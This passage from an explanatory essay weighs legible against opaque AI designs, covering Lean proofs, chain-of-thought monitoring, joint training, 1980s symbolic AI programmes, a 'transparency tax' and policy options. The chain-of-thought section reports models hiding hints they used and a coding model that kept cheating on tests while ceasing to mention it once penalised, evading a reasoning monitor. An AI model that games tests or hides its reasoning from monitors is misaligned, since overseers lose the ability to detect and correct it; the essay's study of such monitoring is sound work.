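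Mixed designs had not fallen behind, however. Harmonic's Aristotle system, which combines informal reasoning with Lean, also solved five of the 2025 problems, and Lean checked every step. In January 2026, Aristotle and OpenAI's general model GPT-5.2 together solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Their proof was in Lean, and a researcher then had to translate it back into ordinary mathematics so that people could follow it.

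During 2026 general models also produced Lean proofs themselves, which suggests a smaller but more durable role for the formal part of a mixed design. Developers no longer need to build a special system around the proof checker, since a general model can use it much as a programmer uses a compiler. The checker still guarantees that each step follows, and a better network can't replace that guarantee. But as with verified software, this helps only where people can state formally what they want, which they can do for few tasks outside mathematics and programming.

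### Chain of thought

The most widely used legible layer is the chain of thought, the text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers. It came about largely by accident. In 2022 Google researchers showed one of their largest models a few worked examples so that it would write out its steps too, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 18% to 57%. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, are trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. Writing readable steps made these models more capable, whereas making a system legible usually makes it less capable.

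The structure of the network explains part of the gain. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers. If it has 100 layers and must answer immediately, it can do at most 100 steps of calculation in a row. If it first writes 500 tokens, each new token can build on the earlier ones, and the limit rises to about 50,000 steps. Results from the last layer can return to the first only as written tokens, so when a problem needs more steps in a row than the layers allow, some of the work has to appear in the text.

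On easier questions, a model's chain of thought can be a poor guide to its actual computation. In 2025 Anthropic researchers put hints to the answers into test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. A chain of thought is more likely to reflect the real computation when the task is too hard to do without it, when the words keep their ordinary meanings, and when training hasn't rewarded the model for making the text look good.

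Even an incomplete record of a model's reasoning can be useful. In a 2025 OpenAI experiment, a monitor that read a coding model's reasoning caught 95% of its systematic cheating on tests, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions. But when the researchers penalised the model for writing about cheating, it mentioned cheating less and still cheated. They therefore advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on the chain of thought.

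The search for performance also puts pressure on readable reasoning. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, whether or not the steps in between are in good English. Developers pay for every token, so they have a reason to favour short, compressed reasoning. Text also carries much less data than a model's internal state. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits, while an internal list of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each holds 32,768. A model that fed such lists straight back to its first layer could pass on nearly 2,000 times as much data per step, none of it in words. Researchers at Meta tested a design of this type in 2024. If it becomes much more capable than reasoning in text, developers who keep the readable version will have to accept a less capable model.

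In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than before. A company has little to gain from saying this about its own product, which makes the report more credible. It fits the worry that readability declines as capability grows, though one model can't establish a trend. A more capable model may also do more of its reasoning inside its layers, in which case even perfectly clear text would reveal less.

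### Whether training erodes the interfaces

Ought gave a general reason to expect legible structures to become less legible. Developers may start with a sensible division into parts, but they can almost always improve the whole system's measured performance by training all the parts together. This, in Ought's words, "messes with the meaning of the components", and soon nobody can interpret a part by itself.

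For example, suppose the lender replaces the three-line program with a network that predicts repayment from stated income and debt repayments, then trains it together with the network that reads payslips. An applicant earns 3,000 a month and repays 1,000, so her debts take 33% of her income. Her payslip shows that she has just changed jobs, which makes default more likely. The payslip can affect the prediction only through the income figure. Joint training may therefore cause the payslip network to output 2,500 for applicants like her, which raises the debt ratio to 40% and improves the prediction. The output is still labelled "income", but it now mixes income with job security, and a loan officer who relied on it would be misled.

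MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, has this problem from the start. It has separate networks for representing a situation, predicting what follows and evaluating it. Ought points out that DeepMind trained them together to choose good moves, so the network that predicts what follows need not describe the game in a way people could interpret, even though the division of labour looks readable. In industry, Tesla replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving in its driver-assistance software with a single network trained end to end.

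The interfaces that have survived best are those whose meaning training can't change. Lean accepts only valid proofs, however long a developer trains the model that writes them. Stockfish's network has changed many times, but the moves it helps to choose must still follow the rules of chess. Likewise, when a language model calls a calculator or runs a Python program, the tool works only if the request has its ordinary meaning. Drexler adds an economic reason, which is that a system trained with access to an efficient outside resource is under little pressure to develop the same ability internally. These cases suggest that a designed interface lasts when one side of it is fixed, which isn't the case when it connects two networks that learn together.

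Ought hoped that a system could also protect its own structure. One part would propose changes, and another would reject any that made a component's role less clear, even if they improved the overall score. The group admitted that this would protect only individual systems, and only if components that have a role of their own can be distinguished fairly clearly from those that don't.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, trains its driving model end to end. The model's parts used to exchange only an explicit description of the road and the objects on it, but now they also exchange learned numbers that people can't read. The model still produces the readable description because Waymo's safety checks on the car's planned behaviour depend on it.

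## Whether competitive pressure alone closed the transparent route

Developers who let training blur the boundaries between readable parts usually do it to improve performance, and they care about performance partly because they have rivals. It is tempting to go further and blame competition for the whole turn to opaque AI. As an argument, that thesis has three premises:

1. Developers had a legible route to AI as capable as the opaque kind.
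2. The route cost more than a company with rivals could bear.
3. Nothing else blocked it.

If all three are true, an agreement among companies or governments to stop racing would free developers to take the legible route. If the first or third is false, an agreement would only give researchers time to look for a route they might not find.

The first premise has to mean that somebody knew how to build such a system. There may be a capable, understandable design that nobody has thought of, but no company can have rejected it as too expensive.

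### Two government programmes of the 1980s

Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project was the nearest thing to a trial without pressure from neural networks. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched it in 1982, when symbolic AI had most of the field's money and prestige, as a ten-year plan for computers that would reason from stored knowledge. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. If 100 people worked on it for all ten years, the total would be 1,000 person-years, half of what Cycorp put into Cyc.

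The engineers used logic programming, in which a program is a set of facts and rules, and running it means proving a statement from them. The first line of the lender's program would become "refuse X if X missed a payment in the past twelve months". To decide whether to refuse an applicant, the computer tries to prove that it should. The planners wanted machines with many processors that could perform 100 million to a billion reasoning steps a second, when a typical workstation managed about 100,000.

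The engineering largely worked. The project built five parallel machines and used them for legal reasoning, theorem proving and biology, and its own *R&D History of the FGCS Project* describes the result as "the fastest symbol processing machine". But ordinary workstations improved so quickly that they soon outperformed the project's specialized machines. Watkins, in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reprints a New York Times report from June 1992 that the project was ending with many of its goals unmet and with technology that Japan's computer industry didn't want. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. According to the report, the project did train hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers.

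Part of the trouble was a conflict between speed and logic. An ordinary logic program tries one rule and, if that fails, goes back and tries the next. This is hard to coordinate across many processors, so the project's language made the program commit to one rule as soon as its opening condition held, and discard the others. Suppose one rule says you can reach an island by bridge and another says you can reach it by ferry. A program that commits to the bridge and then finds it closed never tries the ferry, and reports that you can't get there. Anyone can read the ferry rule, but the program may still fail to draw the conclusion that follows from it.

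The American response was the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Defense Department spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Its planners modelled it on the Apollo moon programme. Separate teams would develop chips, computer designs and AI software, then join them into a machine that could see, hear, speak and think like a person while running ten billion instructions a second. By 1985 the initiative had 92 projects at 60 institutions. It produced a vehicle that could steer itself, but not general machine intelligence. It also produced a logistics planner that by 1995 had reportedly saved as much money as the department's research agency had spent on AI in thirty years. In 1987 a new head of the office in charge cut the AI funding heavily because he expected more from other technologies.

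Neither programme lost to neural networks, which were not yet strong enough to compete. Both faced rivalry between countries, but it favoured symbolic AI. Creative Computing (1984), an American magazine, quoted a Japanese statement that the work would give the country "bargaining power", and Britain and the European Community started programmes of their own. Competition therefore pushes developers towards whatever they expect to work, opaque or not, and in 1982 many governments expected logic and readable rules to work.

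### Whether the trial was fair

A defender of legible AI can answer that the programmes came too early. John McCarthy, the symbolic AI pioneer who invented the programming language Lisp, said so at the time. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), about a book that urged America to match the Japanese effort, he expected the parallel machines to succeed because building them was straightforward engineering. But he thought common sense needed "fundamental scientific discoveries that cannot be scheduled in advance". He visited the project's institute, asked who was working on common sense, and learned that nobody was.

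McCarthy also warned against an Apollo-style American programme. Apollo had a precise plan from the start, and its managers cut everything outside it. He thought this approach would be disastrous in a field where nobody can predict which research will matter. *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* similarly criticises the Japanese project for a framework better suited to industrial development than to ten years of basic research. The project's own history describes a more flexible process, in which planners worked out the details of each stage at the end of the previous one and set budgets according to results.

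The programmes were also small. In a typical year the Fifth Generation project cost less than 1% of what Japan's electronics and communications industry spent on research and development. Companies have since spent far more on neural networks than the two governments together spent on symbolic AI. Ten years of work on this scale without success is weak evidence that no transparent route exists.

But these excuses count against the claim that competition alone closed the route. If the programmes failed because too little was known, then lack of knowledge closed the route, and the third premise is false. The first premise also fails, because nobody knew how to build the system. Lenat later took up the work that McCarthy had found missing, at a consortium that American companies had formed in response to the Japanese effort. His project, Cyc, stalled.

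In a weaker version of the thesis, competition stopped people from searching for a legible route. McCarthy's review gives this some support. He complained that the hope of quick applications had drawn too many students away from basic research. That is a kind of competitive pressure, though it came from the market for expert systems. After 2012 the success of neural networks probably drew away many more. This version is plausible for the past decade or so, but much less convincing for the decades before, when most AI researchers worked on symbolic methods and did not find such a route.

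Weak computers are a less convincing explanation. An ordinary laptop now runs more than the ten billion instructions a second that Strategic Computing aimed for, and anyone can run a symbolic program from the 1980s on it. Extra speed helps little with search. If a program has ten choices at every step, each further step takes ten times as much work, so a computer a million times faster can look only six steps further ahead in the same time.

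### The hardware lottery

The kind of computer matters as well as its speed. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its day rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the neural network, for which researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s. But ordinary processors handled instructions one at a time and moved all their data through a single channel to memory. That made them very slow at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does.

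Deep networks became practical only after researchers began using graphics chips made for video games in the 2000s. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores for a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

For most of this time the lottery favoured symbolic AI. Its main languages, Lisp and Prolog, handled logical expressions well and neural networks badly. Most of the specialised AI machines built in the 1980s, including the Fifth Generation's, were also better suited to logic. Symbolic AI had suitable tools, money and prestige, so bad luck with hardware can't explain why it never reached broad competence.

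Today the hardware lottery may work against legible designs, because chip makers build for the matrix multiplications in ordinary neural networks. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, which were meant to recognise objects from any angle and needed different operations. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips specialised for the usual networks. She puts the cost of a new chip at $30–80 million and the development time at two to three years, so manufacturers design for programs that already have customers.

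This can produce a vicious circle in which legible networks stay expensive because no chip suits them, and nobody builds the chip because few customers want expensive networks. Competition would then raise the transparency tax as well as discourage companies from paying it. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives a similar warning about generative AI, citing text diffusion as an approach developers might neglect because it lacks efficient hardware. This has not stopped all work on the approach, however, since Steerling-8B is a text diffusion model.

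Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to say whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. In 2020, when training GPT-3 had cost an estimated $12 million, she also doubted that making networks larger would keep bringing worthwhile gains. Developers have since spent much more and gained a great deal from it, so the success of dense networks now looks less like luck.

### Sparse networks on present chips

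Networks with mostly zero weights are the best test of whether hardware causes the tax. Hooker thought the next few generations of chips or specialised software would probably be able to handle irregularly placed zeros. Five years later, Gao and colleagues explained why this is difficult.

Graphics chips multiply numbers in whole blocks. In a network where one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of 128 × 256 weights contains only about 33 that affect the result, but the chip multiplies all 32,768.

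The chip also has general-purpose circuits that can skip the zeros. On Nvidia's H100, these perform about 60 trillion operations a second, compared with 989 trillion for the circuits that multiply blocks. At that ratio, skipping zeros should save time once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that it saved time only below 1%, probably because the chip loses time fetching weights scattered across its memory. Recent chips can also skip some zeros if every group of four weights contains two, but this can at most double the speed, and the team usually gained less.

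A chip designed for sparse networks would do better, but the team thinks it could never be as efficient as a dense chip. It would need wiring to carry any weight to any multiplier, and that wiring would take up space that a dense chip can fill with more multipliers. If the team is right, sparse weights have a physical disadvantage that a different history of chip design would not have removed. The estimate that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute doesn't separate the part that better hardware could save from the rest.

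The two shares are easier to separate for the ParityTransformer, which limits the features entering each MLP. Most of its tax of about 8 to 14 comes from the extra training text it needs. Even if a chip ran the filter with no overhead, the tax would still be roughly 7 to 9, so unsuitable chips account for little of it.

### Converting the tax into years

A tax on compute can also cost a developer time. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, the compute used to train the leading models grows about fivefold a year. Suppose the developer of a legible design always has as much compute as the leading companies, but needs *T* times as much to reach the same capability. It will then get there

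*t* = ln *T* / ln 5

years after they do. The table shows this delay, along with two variations. In one, compute only doubles each year. In the other, it grows fivefold and better training methods also cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, for both kinds of design.

| Transparency tax | Delay at fivefold growth | Delay if compute only doubles | Delay at fivefold growth with better methods |
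|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.3 years | 3.0 years | 0.8 years |
| 14 | 1.6 years | 3.8 years | 1.0 years |
| 100 | 2.9 years | 6.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 1,000 | 4.3 years | 10.0 years | 2.6 years |

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. A tax of only 1.7 would cause the same delay at fivefold growth. The ParityTransformer would be delayed four to five times as long, and sparse weights about nine to thirteen times as long.

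The calculation assumes the tax stays the same as models grow, although researchers have measured it only on models far smaller than the leading ones. It also assumes that only compute is scarce. If an ordinary model trains on 15 trillion tokens, a ParityTransformer would need 100 to 140 trillion to match it, and the supply of good text does not grow fivefold a year. The calculation also leaves out the time people need to work out what the readable parts mean.

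Waiting is also a poor answer to higher running costs. Investors can increase a training budget, but customers pay for computing each time they use a model, and that computing gets cheaper only as chips and methods improve. If a dollar bought 40% more computing each year, a ParityTransformer that ran 1.2 to 2.1 times slower than a dense model would take between six months and just over two years to become as cheap to run as the dense model is today. A sparse network that needed 100 times as much computing would take almost fourteen years.

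The second premise therefore seems true of sparse weights. It is less certain for the ParityTransformer, because some customers might accept a model that is 15 to 20 months behind if they could inspect more of it. People already use open-weight models that are behind the best, but the benefit they get is being able to run and change the model themselves. Nobody has tested how long a delay customers would accept for a model they could inspect more fully.

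Competition explains why companies don't choose transparent models when they know how much more those models would cost. As far as outsiders can tell, no leading developer has accepted that extra cost for its main model. But estimates of the extra cost for language models date only from late 2025 onwards. When developers turned to neural networks in the 2010s, nobody had a transparent language model to offer them, even at ten or a hundred times the cost.

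These tradeoffs also make a system only partly legible. Nobody has a design, whatever the tradeoffs, for a system that has a language model's broad abilities and whose makers can say what every part does. Competition may have reduced the effort to find one, but it can't be why companies don't build such a system today.

### What a coordinated slowdown would change

In 2026 prominent people in AI began to call for an agreement to relieve competitive pressure. A letter in July, *Pacing the Frontier*, raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown, and in September Amodei called for "an extra year or two" in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By the formula above, one year makes up for a tax of 5 and two years for a tax of 25, which would cover the ParityTransformer but not sparse weights.

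Whether legible designs would catch up depends on what the agreement limits. Suppose every developer agrees to use no more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A legible design that needs ten times as much compute for the same capability could then match only an opaque model trained with 10²⁵ operations, and would stay behind opaque models trained at the limit for as long as the limit lasted. To let it catch up, the agreement would have to restrict opaque models alone, or limit how capable a model may be and leave developers free to use more compute to make it legible.

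A general limit could still give researchers time to reduce the disadvantage of partly legible designs. A fully legible design would need the kind of discoveries McCarthy said nobody could schedule, and an extra year or two might not be enough to make them. But researchers would no longer need to have a competitive design ready by the time the next opaque model is released.

### A law requiring transparency

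In a 2020 discussion with Filan about what it costs to understand a network, Shah imagined a more direct remedy, a law that would ban AI systems above a certain amount of compute unless people understood their mechanisms. He thought transparency research would make the law cheaper to obey and so easier to accept. Filan doubted that small improvements would matter, because other laws against building powerful AI would look better if transparency barely worked or was extremely expensive. In his view, research would help only if it made this law the best one available.

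The effect of such a law would depend on the size of the tax. Under a legal limit of *X* operations, a company could train an opaque model with just under *X*, or a legible one with as many as it liked. With a tax of *T*, the legible model would need *T* × *X* operations to be as capable as the best opaque model the law allowed. A company that couldn't pay for that many would get a more capable model by training an opaque one just under the limit.

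With a tax of 10 and compute growing fivefold a year, a company that can use *X* operations today could use 10*X* in about 1.4 years. With a tax of 1,000, it would need 4.3 years to reach 1,000*X*. Until then, the law would act as a simple cap on training. Lawmakers would also have to keep lowering the limit to hold opaque models at the same capability, because better methods would let developers achieve more with *X* operations.

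The effect of such a law would depend heavily on how it defined transparency. Filan's standard requires that a model's makers be able to explain it as well as laptop makers can explain a laptop. No large language model meets that standard, so a law that used it would amount to a ban above the limit. A weaker standard might accept a layer of named concepts like Steerling-8B's, which seems to require few extra resources but leaves the main part of the network unexplained.

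Shah also suggested a use for transparency that would take much less labour. Developers could train a small system in a test environment, then examine its mechanisms to see whether it had learned some prohibited kind of reasoning. However, a large model might learn something that the small one did not.

A national law would leave foreign competitors free to build opaque systems, and the response to Japan's project shows how seriously governments take the risk of falling behind in AI. Within one country, though, a legal requirement can remove the competitive disadvantage of building legible systems, because it applies to every company. Mortgage lenders already have to explain their decisions, and none of them can win customers by ignoring that requirement. They can comply because legible credit models exist and often predict about as well as opaque ones, whereas developers of language models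 would first have to invent a legible design.
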